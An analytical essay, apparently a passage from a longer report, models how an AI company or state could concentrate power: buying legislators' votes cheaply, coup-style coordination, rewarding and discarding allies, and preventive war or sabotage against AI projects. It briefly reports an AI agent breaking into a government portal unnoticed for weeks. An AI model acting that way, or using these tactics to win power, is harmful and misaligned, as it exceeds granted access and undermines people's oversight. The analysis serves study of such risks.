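Bateman also said that film studios and streaming services expected to beat AI video companies by adopting AI themselves, and she thought they were wrong. Park and Tegmark conclude that the studios underestimated a threat they shared with their writers. But a studio could judge the threat correctly and still adopt AI if it was more worried about its writers or a rival studio.

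This is *factional conflict*, which differs from free riding. Free riders leave the work to others but are glad if it succeeds. A faction that adopts AI to defeat a rival strengthens the rising actor, and may do so even if resisting required no sacrifice. Olson observes that members of a faction often share the aim of defeating another faction, and then treats each faction as a group with its own common interest.

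In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two political parties each have 50 units of power. An AI company offers both parties its systems for campaigning and governing, and gains influence over any party that accepts.

| | Party B refuses | Party B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Party A refuses** | A 50, B 50, company 0 | A 20, B 65, company 15 |
| **Party A adopts** | A 65, B 20, company 15 | A 35, B 35, company 30 |

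Party A does better by adopting, whether or not B does, and the same is true of B. So both adopt and end up with 35 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had refused. This happens even though neither is mistaken about the company. A more dangerous company wouldn't necessarily lead them to refuse together. If it took 60 when both adopted, each party would have 20, which is still better than refusing alone and ending up with 10.

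Both parties would gain from a rule that kept the company out, if each trusted that the rule would bind the other. That trust may be hard to build because the party in office has the most control over enforcement.

People who worry about AI also disagree about what the problem is. AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the best-known warnings about AI concern technical bias or human extinction, and often have little to do with people's material lives. It wants campaigns about jobs, wages and prices. Security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology have other priorities. The survey's foreword recommends more capacity to test AI systems, which would not help a writer whose employer can replace her with a model that passes every test. Some of these specialists may also want American companies to stay ahead of China,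 and so oppose limits that a union would welcome.

Parties are also divided internally. AI Now, an advocacy group, points out that Donald Trump campaigned on a message for working people but has since sought the loyalty of technology and financial elites, and it hopes to exploit the contradiction. An article it cites describes a battle between Steve Bannon and Elon Musk over the future of Trump's movement. This is AI Now's view of its opponents' weaknesses, so it is limited evidence of how deep the split goes or whether either side would vote to restrain AI companies.

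The AI Now Institute also gives examples of groups that cooperate, or could, without agreeing about AI. Both free-market and progressive groups object to tax breaks for data centres. Environmental groups, campaigners for cheaper electricity and rural residents have their own reasons to oppose new sites. Such alliances are easier to form because members don't have to agree on whether AI mainly threatens jobs, democracy or human survival. But they may be short-lived, because a free-market group that dislikes subsidies may have no objection to a data centre that a company builds entirely with its own money.

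### Elites who gain from a divided public

An elite may also divide the public for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Polarization by Design*, a single elite needs a majority for its policy, but its preference can change from one period to the next. Because the cost of shifting opinion rises faster than the size of the shift, the elite can benefit from keeping the public closely divided, so that a small shift is enough to change the majority.

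Suppose the elite gains 1 from getting its preferred policy and pays $10x^2$ to shift a share $x$ of the public. If 80% of people support one policy and the elite comes to prefer the other, it has to move opinion by 30 percentage points, at a cost of 0.9. If only 55% support the first policy, it has to move opinion by just five points, at a cost of 0.025. An evenly divided public therefore protects the elite from a large cost if its preference changes, and a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split.

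Competition between elites can reverse this effect. Suppose two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. If one leaves the public evenly divided, the other can easily win a majority on its turn. But the rival will not try to shift more than about 32% of the public, because the effort would outweigh the value of success, which is set at 1. The elite in power can therefore protect its policy by raising support to about 82%, which leaves the public less divided.

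This protection fails if persuasion becomes very cheap. When a shift costs only $4x^2$, the rival can afford to move half the public even if support is unanimous. In the paper's simulations of a long contest, expensive persuasion can similarly keep the public united, while very cheap persuasion brings back the even split. If AI sharply lowers the cost of persuasion, competition between elites may not keep the public united for long.

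The model doesn't show that an evenly divided public would find it harder to unite against a rising actor, because it defines polarization as disagreement over one policy. People could be split over taxes and still agree about AI. The consensus that competing elites create could also favour the rising actor, since each elite builds support for the policies it wants to protect.

### Whether a few leaders could settle the matter

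Some people think these difficulties matter less than they seem because only a few leaders would have to agree. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and China's leader, control much of the most advanced AI development. If they wanted to stop, they would have the money, staff and contacts to work out how to check that everyone complied. Olson's theory partly supports this view, because members of such a small group can notice when one of them fails to do their share.

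But each of them must also prefer an agreement to a race. Suppose two companies can either divide the gains from AI equally or race. In a race, each has a 49% chance of taking everything, and there is a 2% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A leader who values half the gains at half the whole will agree, since a 49% chance of everything is worth slightly less. A leader who thinks half is worth only 40% of the whole will race. So will one who wrongly puts the company's chance of winning at 60%, or who thinks the rival's AI would be disastrous and the company's own would be safe. Hadshar noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI companies are already trying to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence, and that the United States is seeking dominance in AI, although this may encourage others to race.

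Company heads may also have less freedom than they appear to. Most depend on investors and boards who support them because they are building AI, and a chief executive who stopped building it might soon be replaced. If all the leading companies agreed to stop, the next group of developers could catch up, and the agreement would then have to include them too.

Companies may also fail to stop a government, even when there are only a few of them. In Hadshar's example, a head of state wants military AI that is loyal to him personally. Several companies could supply it, so refusing works only if they all refuse. If there are five suppliers and each has an independent 10% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 41%.

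Most importantly, the leaders in this argument are mostly rising actors, and their agreements may not help those who stand to lose. They could end a dangerous race and still keep the best systems for themselves. In the interview, Qureshi suggested that a group of executives from evenly matched companies could hold intolerably concentrated power, and Hadshar agreed. Legislators, workers and smaller companies would then face a group of rising actors who had already learned to cooperate.

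## How a rising actor wins allies among those it threatens

Suppose a legislature of 100 members is about to vote on a law that would make an AI company share control of its systems, and 60 members support it. If the company persuades 11 of the supporters to switch, the law fails by 51 votes to 49. If it persuades 21 of them to stay home, the law fails by 40 votes to 39. In both cases the company needs to persuade only a minority of its opponents, which counts against the fourth premise of the optimistic argument, that the rising actor will not win threatened actors over one by one.

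In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said she mainly imagines powerful AI organisations making deals, giving others what they want so the organisations can carry on with their plans. Money is the simplest thing to offer, and an ally who gets it in advance keeps it even if the alliance ends. A position, such as a seat on a council, usually lasts only as long as the person who granted it allows. Protection from a rival is valuable only while the rival is dangerous. In the Apex story, fear of China leads the US government to bring Apex into Project Fortress. Access to the best AI may be the cheapest thing for a developer to offer, because serving one more user costs little. The developer can also switch it off, so an ally who relies on it for advice or for winning elections may find it hard to leave.

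### Buying a committee for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that bribing five people can cost much less than bribing one if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority on a measure that would help the rising actor and cost each member 10. Without any offer from the rising actor, all five would vote no. The rising actor promises 11 to anyone whose yes vote is decisive, meaning the measure would have failed without it, and 0.01 for any other yes vote. The table shows what a member ends up with.

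| Yes votes among the other four | If the member votes yes | If the member votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.01 (measure fails) | 0 (measure fails) |
| 2 | 11 − 10 = 1 (measure passes) | 0 (measure fails) |
| 3 or 4 | 0.01 − 10 = −9.99 (measure passes) | −10 (measure passes) |

Each member does better by voting yes in every row, so all five vote yes. The measure needs only three votes, so no single member's vote changes the outcome. The rising actor pays 0.05 in total, and the members together lose almost 50. A single person with the power to decide would have demanded at least 10.

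The members can't solve this by agreeing to vote no, because each of them still gains by breaking the agreement. If the rising actor made its offer to only four members, the measure would pass four to one, and again no single vote would decide the outcome. An observer would see broad support for a measure that every member opposed.

In a 2004 working-paper version, Dal Bó suggests this may explain why some interest groups get so much from politicians for so little money. He cites American data in which the groups' political benefits averaged around 10,000 times their spending. That ratio doesn't show how much of the benefit the spending caused, so it is weak evidence that anyone bribes committees in this way.

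### What the cheap bribe depends on

The rising actor can keep its cost at 0.05 only if it sees how each member voted. Under a secret ballot it can't tell whose vote was decisive, so it can only pay according to the result. It then has to promise three members slightly more than 10 each if the measure passes, which raises its cost to just over 30. A measure worth 35 to the rising actor would still pass, even though the committee would lose 50.

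A secret ballot also hides members' votes from their constituents. Suppose votes are public and a member needs 2 to make up for the guilt or lost electoral support that a yes vote would bring. The rising actor must then pay just over 8 to win four members. This is far less than it would pay under a secret ballot, but constituents at least learn whom to remove. Dal Bó concludes that general elections should be secret, and that legislatures should vote in public if their constituents are well informed and hold them firmly to account. A government may be able to get round this accountability by promising a public project to any district whose representative casts a decisive vote, since voters would then have no reason to punish the representative for voting yes.

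A binding pact among the members gives better protection. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that anyone who votes yes must pay the others 20. A token payment would then persuade nobody. But somebody has to enforce the pact, and the members have to be able to afford the penalty. Dal Bó thinks disciplined political parties can make such agreements possible.

Requiring unanimity also works, because every yes vote is then decisive and the rising actor has to pay all five members 11 each. Dal Bó considers a committee that can switch to this rule by a secret vote after hearing the offers. If the switch needs all five votes, the rising actor can prevent it by paying one member just over 10. If any one member can trigger the switch, the rising actor has to pay all five, but any member could then also veto a good measure.

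The members must also believe the promise of 11. Dal Bó justifies this assumption with the example of a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for paying. A rising actor that expects to need nobody's goodwill after the vote has no such reason to pay. If members see only a 50% chance of payment, a member who casts the decisive vote gains 5.5 on average and loses 10. The rising actor could raise its promise to 25 at no extra cost, since it doesn't expect any vote to be decisive, but members might find the larger promise even harder to believe.

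Finally, the rising actor must be the only one making offers. A rival AI company that would lose from the measure could bid for votes against it, and buying the committee would no longer be almost free. However, Dal Bó notes that a single briber may still face no competition if entering the contest costs even a little.

### When everyone expects the rising actor to win

People may also accept less for their support when they think others have already sold theirs. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, seems to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. In the paper's model, bribing more members than a majority requires makes each one less likely to cast the deciding vote, so each accepts a smaller bribe.

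The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that expectations of this kind decide military coups. He treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers want to avoid a civil war, and ending up on the losing side is dangerous, so they back whoever they expect other officers to back.

For example, suppose an officer's choice won't affect the result. Being on the losing side would cost him 10, and betraying the government would cost him 4 in conscience. If the coup has a chance $p$ of succeeding, he joins when

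$$10(1-p) + 4 < 10p,$$

which means when $p$ is above 70%. An officer who dislikes the government, and would gain 4 from betraying it, joins when $p$ is above 30%. If everyone thinks the coup has an 80% chance, even the loyal officers join and it succeeds. If everyone thinks it has a 20% chance, even the sympathisers hold back and it fails. The officers' loyalties are the same in both cases.

Plotters therefore try to convince each officer that the others are already on their side. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that a broadcast does this better than a tweet because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters gather the top commanders, announce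 that everyone present has agreed to the coup and see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the government, because it is dangerous for them to ask each other which side they support.

Singh's evidence includes a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports that he looked closely at seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Orbach's (2017) review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed there said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers.

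Singh also studied the failed Soviet coup of 1991, in which the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were weak and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off an attack on parliament.

Across the whole dataset, coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them. Singh attributes this to their greater influence over what other officers believe. But generals also tend to command more troops than captains do, so the same pattern would appear if force mattered most.

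Orbach objects that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in one country, and that loyalties mattered more in some earlier coups. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered his generals to suppress the revolt, and nobody important could keep supporting it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, but crowds surrounded their tanks and the coup failed.

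Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the Turkish announcement lacked credibility because it was anonymous and a newscaster read it. He may be right, but his theory is difficult to disprove if any failed broadcast can be blamed on a poor message. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that is harder for the theory to explain, because the plotters controlled the message and loyal officers arrested them anyway. Expectations probably decide the outcome when officers care little about who governs, and matter less when officers have strong loyalties.

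People could side with a rising actor in AI because they expect others to, as officers do in a coup. If every ministry and bank believes that the others will soon depend on one company, each has a reason to sign a contract early, and the contracts then seem to confirm the belief. Opponents would have more time to consult each other than officers do, however, because a coup is usually over within hours.

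The rising actor could also make its supporters compete for favours. *Pivotal Patronage* (2009) models voting districts that want favours from a political party. A district's votes are more likely to affect who gets the favours than who wins the election, particularly when everyone expects that party to win. Similarly, a region might support a dominant AI company hoping to get its next datacentre, even if it would prefer a less dominant company.

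### Why rulers reward allies, and when they stop

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed *selectorate theory* to explain how rulers treat the people who keep them in power. The *selectorate* is everyone who could have a say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. A ruler who needs only a few supporters can reward them with money and privileges. A ruler who needs millions does better spending on things everyone can use, such as roads and schools, because private rewards would be very small per person.

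Members of a small coalition also have a strong reason to stay loyal if many others could take their places. Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters out of 1,000 candidates and will pay each of them 100 over ten years. A challenger offers one supporter 60 to change sides, and will also pay each member of his new coalition 100 over ten years. If he too needs only 100 people and picks them at random from the candidates, the defector has a 10% chance of a place. Changing sides is then worth 70, less than the 100 for staying, so the supporter stays loyal. If the ruler and the challenger each needed 500 people, changing sides would be worth 110 and the supporter would defect.

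AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs by doing the work of officials and soldiers. Suppose the number falls from 100 to 20. The ruler could double each remaining supporter's pay from 100 to 200, and his total bill would still fall from 10,000 to 4,000. The other 80 would lose their pay, but the 20 who stayed would have good reason to approve of the change. Those 20 would also be less likely to find a place with a challenger who needed only 20 supporters himself.

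Shrinking a coalition may be dangerous for the ruler. *Coups* (2025), an article that extends selectorate theory, finds that a coup is more likely when the coalition is near the size that benefits its members least, which is small or intermediate. A ruler might have to pass through that range on the way to needing almost nobody. Running short of money is also risky, because officers may look for a new leader when a government can no longer pay them, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*. A ruler with a large income from AI would be less likely to run short.

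Allies keep some influence as long as the ruler needs them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave power back after widespread dissatisfaction, because the country could not function well without the cooperation of the rest of society. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let a future regime replace people who refuse to cooperate.

### Whether allies would foresee this and refuse

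An ally who understands selectorate theory knows that his rewards may stop once AI can do his job. Because of the commitment problem, he can't rely on a promise that they will continue. Whether he should therefore refuse to help depends on how much his refusal would achieve.

Suppose the rising actor offers 20 in advance to someone whose position is worth 100 to him and who will certainly lose it if the shift in power succeeds. If his refusal would raise the chance of stopping the shift by five percentage points, refusing is worth 5 to him, so he takes the money. A general whose refusal would raise the chance by 50 points would turn down the same offer, because refusing is worth 50 to him. Twenty people who each add five points could together raise the chance of stopping the shift from zero to 100 percent, yet each would accept. The rising actor would pay 400 in total, and they would lose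 positions worth 2,000.

So foresight prevents a deal only when the ally can greatly affect the outcome by himself. Otherwise, it mainly changes what he asks for. A careful ally would want money in advance, or property that the rising actor can't reach, and would not much value an office or a subscription to the best AI. He might also demand lasting control, such as a veto over the instructions that govern the AI. If he got it, the rising actor would have to share power, which is a form of blocking.

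Fear can also push people towards the rising actor. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models coups in which the winners purge the losers, so undecided people join early instead of waiting to see who wins. A reputation for cruelty helps plotters up to a point, but if they seem too cruel, joining them is no longer worthwhile either. A rising actor that had already discarded one group of allies might similarly have trouble recruiting the next, although by then it might not need them.

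### Allies who prefer the money

Some people might ally with a rising actor even if they expected to lose all their power. Hadshar worries that high returns to capital could lead many of today's elites to "sell their birthright".

But an investor would receive high returns on capital whether he supported the rising actor or opposed it, so the returns alone give him no reason to support it. They do give him a reason to oppose a ban on advanced AI, because he would lose them. A rule that allowed the technology but divided control over it could let him keep both his wealth and some of his power. Hadshar's point therefore better explains why elites would resist a ban than why they would let one actor take over.

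Wealth may also be insecure without power. Suppose an investor becomes 100 times richer, but each year there is a 5% chance that the people in charge will confiscate everything. The chance that he still has the money after 20 years is about 36%, and the chance that his family has it after 40 years is about 13%. An investor who mainly wants to avoid ruin would reject that risk, though one who cares only about average returns might accept it.

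Other allies could be deceived about what they are accepting. Qureshi described elites whose more powerful friends mislead them into expecting "a piece of this pie". Better information could turn these people into opponents, for example if an audit revealed that the council seats they were promised carry no real authority. The same audit would make no difference to an investor who already knew this and preferred the money. Changing his mind would take a better offer, a penalty for accepting or a way to keep the wealth without giving up power.

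An ally who knowingly accepts the bargain may also give away power that belongs to others. A legislator who sells his vote gives up some of his constituents' influence as well as his own, and they receive none of the money.

The rising actor could try to pay the constituents directly. Because votes are secret, it would have to base rewards on the election result, perhaps with larger state payments if its candidate won. In Dal Bó's committee model, paying by result requires fully compensating a majority for what they lose. Few actors could afford to do this for a whole electorate, but one that received most of the income from AI might be able to, especially if voters underestimated what their political power was worth.

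## When rival states try to stop a rising power

In July 1914 German leaders were willing to risk a war across Europe, partly because they expected Russia to become much stronger. A stronger Russia could have acted more aggressively in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Austrian and German leaders feared that this would destabilise Austria-Hungary from within.

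A rival government has its own army, spies and treasury, so it might stop an AI-enabled power shift even if legislators, companies and workers had all failed, though the attempt might start a war.

### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of it should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states still fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is a commitment problem, which arises because no court or police force can hold a state to its promises, and a state that is growing stronger will later be able to demand more than it promised to accept.

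Suppose two states divide 100 between them every year. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 10 a year from then on because of the war. One state now has a 60% chance of winning, so it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 a year from war, and its rival can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

Now suppose the first state knows that its chance of winning will fall to 20% next year and stay there. War will then be worth only 10 to it, and its rival will have no reason to offer more than that. Each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, a *discount factor* of 0.9. This year therefore carries a tenth of the total weight, and all later years together carry nine tenths. The most the rising state can do is to hand over the whole 100 this year, which makes peace worth

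$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19.$$

War is worth 50 to the declining state, so it fights. Both states would be better off if the rising state promised 60 a year forever and kept its promise, but nothing would stop it from offering 10 next year.

A small decline doesn't have this effect. If the chance of winning will fall only to 57%, war next year will be worth 47, and peace is worth up to $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 47 = 52.3$. The rising state can keep the peace by giving its rival 77 this year.

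Neither state in the example misjudges or hates the other. The declining state need not expect an attack. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great influence over the price of oil. A government could similarly fear a foreign lead in AI because of the terms it would later have to accept on trade, technology or territory.

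The declining state is more likely to go to war here if it is patient, because the rising state can offer it a lot now but little later. If it valued next year only half as much as this year, peace would be worth 55 to it and it would accept.

The historical record fits the model less neatly. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans, but German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but it took other causes to start one.

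### How large and how fast the shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for fighting. Let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting at time $t$, $B$ the total they could share in peace and $\delta$ the discount factor. The two states fight when

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

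The left side measures how much power shifts in one period. The right side is the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the two states save by not fighting. In yearly averages, the fall to 20% raises the rising state's war value from 30 to 70. The left side is then 0.9 × 70 − 30 = 33, which exceeds the right side, 100 − 80 = 20, so they fight.

Powell's condition is more favourable to peace than the example, because under it the declining state keeps all the later savings from peace. After the shift, the rising state would take only the 70 it could win by fighting, leaving its rival 30 instead of 10. Peace would then be worth 37 to the declining state, which is still less than 50. The difference matters for smaller shifts. If the rising state takes all the later savings, the declining state fights when its chance of winning is about to drop below roughly 54%. If the declining state keeps them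 all, the figure is roughly 34%. If its chance is about to drop to between those two levels, peace depends on how the two states expect to share the savings.

How fast power shifts matters as much as how far it shifts. In the model, the declining state's chance of winning a war could fall from 60% to 20% without giving it a reason to fight, provided the fall took at least six years (for example, to about 54%, 48%, 41%, 34%, 25% and then 20%). Slowing AI development might therefore prevent a war even if the same country ended up ahead. But for most of those years the rising state would have to give up nearly everything the two were dividing, which a government leading in AI seems unlikely to do. Real governments may therefore tolerate less of a shift than the model implies.

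A temporary lead is dangerous for a different reason. RAND sets out two views of an early AI lead, and on one of them rivals soon erode it. A leading state that expects this is in the position of a declining state. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning a war now and expects that chance to fall to 40%. War now is worth 70 to it, while peace is worth at most 55, even if its rival later lets it keep everything the two sides gain by not fighting. The leader therefore has a reason to fight before its lead disappears.

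A state starts a *preventive* war because it expects to weaken, and a *pre-emptive* war because whoever attacks first has an advantage. Fearon compares the conditions for pre-emptive war to two gunfighters who would both rather live in peace, though either could safely shoot the other in the back. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his ideas to a race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that hidden information and, above all, commitment problems create "a significant risk of pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence.

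The main reason to doubt this is how destructive a war between nuclear powers would be. If each side lost more than 50 a year from war instead of 10, the declining state in the example would keep the peace even if its chance of winning were about to fall to 20%. The leading AI states have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could easily be that destructive. A government might still attack if it expected its rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless, because it would then lose what made war too damaging for others. Otherwise it has more reason to look for measures short of war.

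A ruler may also go to war when peace would be better for the country. Suppose a country has 50 in peace and a 60% chance of winning 80 in a war, which is worth 48 on average. Whoever rules takes 80%, and the opposition gets the rest. The ruler has a 50% chance of keeping power in peace, but a 90% chance after a victory. Peace is worth 25 to him and war about 35, so he fights. Powell shows that this can happen whenever victory would make a ruler safer at home. A government afraid of losing an election might exaggerate a foreign AI threat for the same reason.

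### Programmes that rivals cannot see

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. The examples so far have left out that choice. If a government's rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it pays off. In the example, a state that openly built the new weapon would end up in a war worth 30 to it. If it didn't build the weapon, it would get at least 30, and perhaps 50. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states don't start programmes their rivals would see, so such programmes don't lead to war, however large the shift they would cause.

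A hidden programme removes this protection. A state may try to finish the programme before anyone notices, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that it exists.

A fairly small suspicion can be enough to make the declining state attack. If its chance of winning stays at 60%, peace is worth up to 55 to it, and if the chance falls to 20%, peace is worth 19. When $q$ is the probability of the fall, peace is worth $55 - 36q$. The state attacks if this is below 50, which happens once $q$ is above about 14%. A government that put $q$ at 20% would therefore attack, and if its estimate were accurate, four out of five such wars would be against a programme that didn't exist.

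The 14% threshold is based on the assumption that the rising state takes all the later savings from peace. If it left them to its rival, the threshold would be about 64%. A rising state that shares these savings generously therefore makes its rivals less likely to attack it by mistake.

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a post for the blog The Duck of Minerva, they argue that the United States attacked mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from any future attempt to remove him. American leaders expected the war to be a much smaller burden than deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also shaken their trust that intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and made them treat unlikely dangers as if they were certain. Saddam let United Nations inspectors return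 in 2002 for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

North Korea had a nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade it. Debs and Monteiro explain this by the terrible damage North Korea could have inflicted on America's allies with ordinary artillery and rockets. The United States also had few military options against North Korea even before it had a bomb, so the bomb would change less.

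This explains why one country was attacked and the other was not, but it assumes that the Bush administration's stated fear was its real motive. Debs and Monteiro admit that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. The political scientist David Lake puts more weight on bias and self-delusion, because Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and Saddam misjudged how determined the Americans were. If Lake is right, better inspections would have helped less than Debs and Monteiro's theory implies.

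Ten years after the invasion of Iraq, they also applied their theory to Iran. They argued that a strike would be costly, would probably not end the nuclear programme and would prevent only a modest shift in power. Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which suggests that governments can weigh the same considerations differently from scholars.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* is more hopeful about uncertainty. The standard models assume that states know how much power is about to shift. In the paper's model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and the results suggest that the standard models predict too many wars. The paper's model doesn't fit AI well. A government that judges a rival's AI by its past progress will overlook a sudden jump, so the peace may last only because nobody saw the danger. If a government has been told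 to expect a jump, it may have a suspicion well above 14% and no way to check it.

A state cannot always correct such mistakes by telling the truth. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew much more than Russia did about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it announced how good its forces were, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. A government with a powerful secret AI system would have the same difficulty. Demonstrating the system could help rivals copy it or defend against it, but without a demonstration they might refuse a compromise they would otherwise accept.

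### Why alliances against a rising state often fail

A state too weak to stop a rising power alone can look for allies, but each ally would prefer the others to do the fighting. A few governments can overcome this collective action problem more easily than millions of workers can, but they face other obstacles.

In *Unanswered Threats*, the political scientist Randall Schweller studies *underbalancing*, which happens when states overlook a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react too weakly. He traces it to four features of domestic politics. The last column of the table applies each one to AI.

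| Feature | What weakens the response | How it could arise with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Leaders disagree about how serious the threat is | One minister expects a rival's AI to be decisive and another thinks it is hype |
| Elite cohesion | Lasting disputes divide the leadership | The defence ministry wants to resist and the finance ministry wants foreign investment |
| Social cohesion | The public is too divided to support a common effort | Many voters distrust their own government more than the foreign one |
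| Government vulnerability | The government is too weak to ask for sacrifices | A shaky coalition dares not cut off popular foreign AI services |

Schweller concludes that fragmented states whose leaders face strong political constraints at home are the most likely to underbalance. His cases include Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the war of the 1860s between Paraguay and an alliance of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay.

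His definition relies on hindsight. As E-International Relations' *Review* of the book quotes it, a state underbalances only if the aggressor is dangerous and no concession could satisfy it. Governments have to decide before they know this. In Powell's account of the 1930s, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office thought Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he was not certain. Britain and France kept making larger concessions to find out what would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly sure that nothing would, and they went to war a few months later. On this reading, uncertainty explains much of the delay, and a more united Britain might have waited too.

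Over a longer span of history, alliances have often failed to stop a rising power. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) draws on specialists in eight state systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. If states reliably joined forces against the strongest, these systems should usually have stayed divided among several powers. Wohlforth and his colleagues concluded that their cases contradict any theory that expects state systems to tend towards balance. A related book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers cases from ancient Assyria, Greece, India and China to the Americas and East Asia.

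Ancient China is perhaps the clearest case of rivals failing to stop a rising power. The other states had generations in which to unite against Qin, but it conquered its last major rival in 221 BC. Around 200 BC, several Greek states asked Rome to help them against Macedon, and about half a century later Rome ruled them all. A country that turns to one AI power for protection from another could end up just as dependent.

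Eight cases are too few to estimate a probability, and ancient states knew far less about each other than modern governments do. Even so, the evidence counts against assuming that other countries would unite against an AI leader. More recently, no coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and scholars spent years trying to explain why. Many governments may have judged that American power didn't threaten them much. If they judge American AI the same way, they will not try to stop it, and they may discover too late that it threatens them more.

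### Deterring an AI project by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a less extreme deterrent than war, the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, a state thinking of using AI to dominate others would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, so it might not try.

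The idea resembles Debs and Monteiro's account of visible programmes and shares its weakness of depending on detection. Suppose two states split 100 evenly, and one of them considers a secret AI project that would let it take 90 a year from next year. If nobody finds the project, it is worth $0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 90 = 86$. If a rival finds it and goes to war, the state gets 30, so it is better off not trying if the chance of discovery is above about 64%. If the rival responds with sabotage, the state loses only what it spent on the project, perhaps 5, and still has 45. Because sabotage is a milder punishment than war, the chance of discovery then has to be above about 88% to deter the project.

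A large datacentre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what runs inside it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its own agent had broken into an Australian government portal. A foreign intelligence service trying to follow a secret project would probably have a harder task. It might do better by recruiting someone on the project's staff, though there will be fewer people to recruit if AI does more of the research.

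Poor detection also leads to attacks on innocent targets. In the earlier example, a state has a 60% chance of winning and fears a fall to 20%. If sabotage would certainly prevent the fall and costs only 2, the state gains by using it if the fall is more than about 6% likely. Without that option, it would go to war if the fall were more than about 14% likely. The option of sabotage therefore prevents some wars but leads to more attacks on projects that were no threat. That may be worthwhile, since a mistaken act of sabotage does much less harm than a mistaken war.

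Sabotage hardly reduces the danger of war if it often fails. If it has only an even chance of working, the state uses it when the likelihood of a fall is between about 11% and 17%, and still prefers war above that. A government can also back up an AI model in several places, in which case sabotage might only delay the project.

R
ival states would also have difficulty setting a threshold for what counts as a bid for dominance. A nuclear test is a distinct event, whereas companies improve their AI models every few months. If each new model reduced a rival's chance of winning by three percentage points, no single release would justify an attack, but twelve of them would reduce it from 60% to 24%. A low threshold would lead states to sabotage ordinary commercial research, while a high one might not be crossed until the leader could already protect itself.

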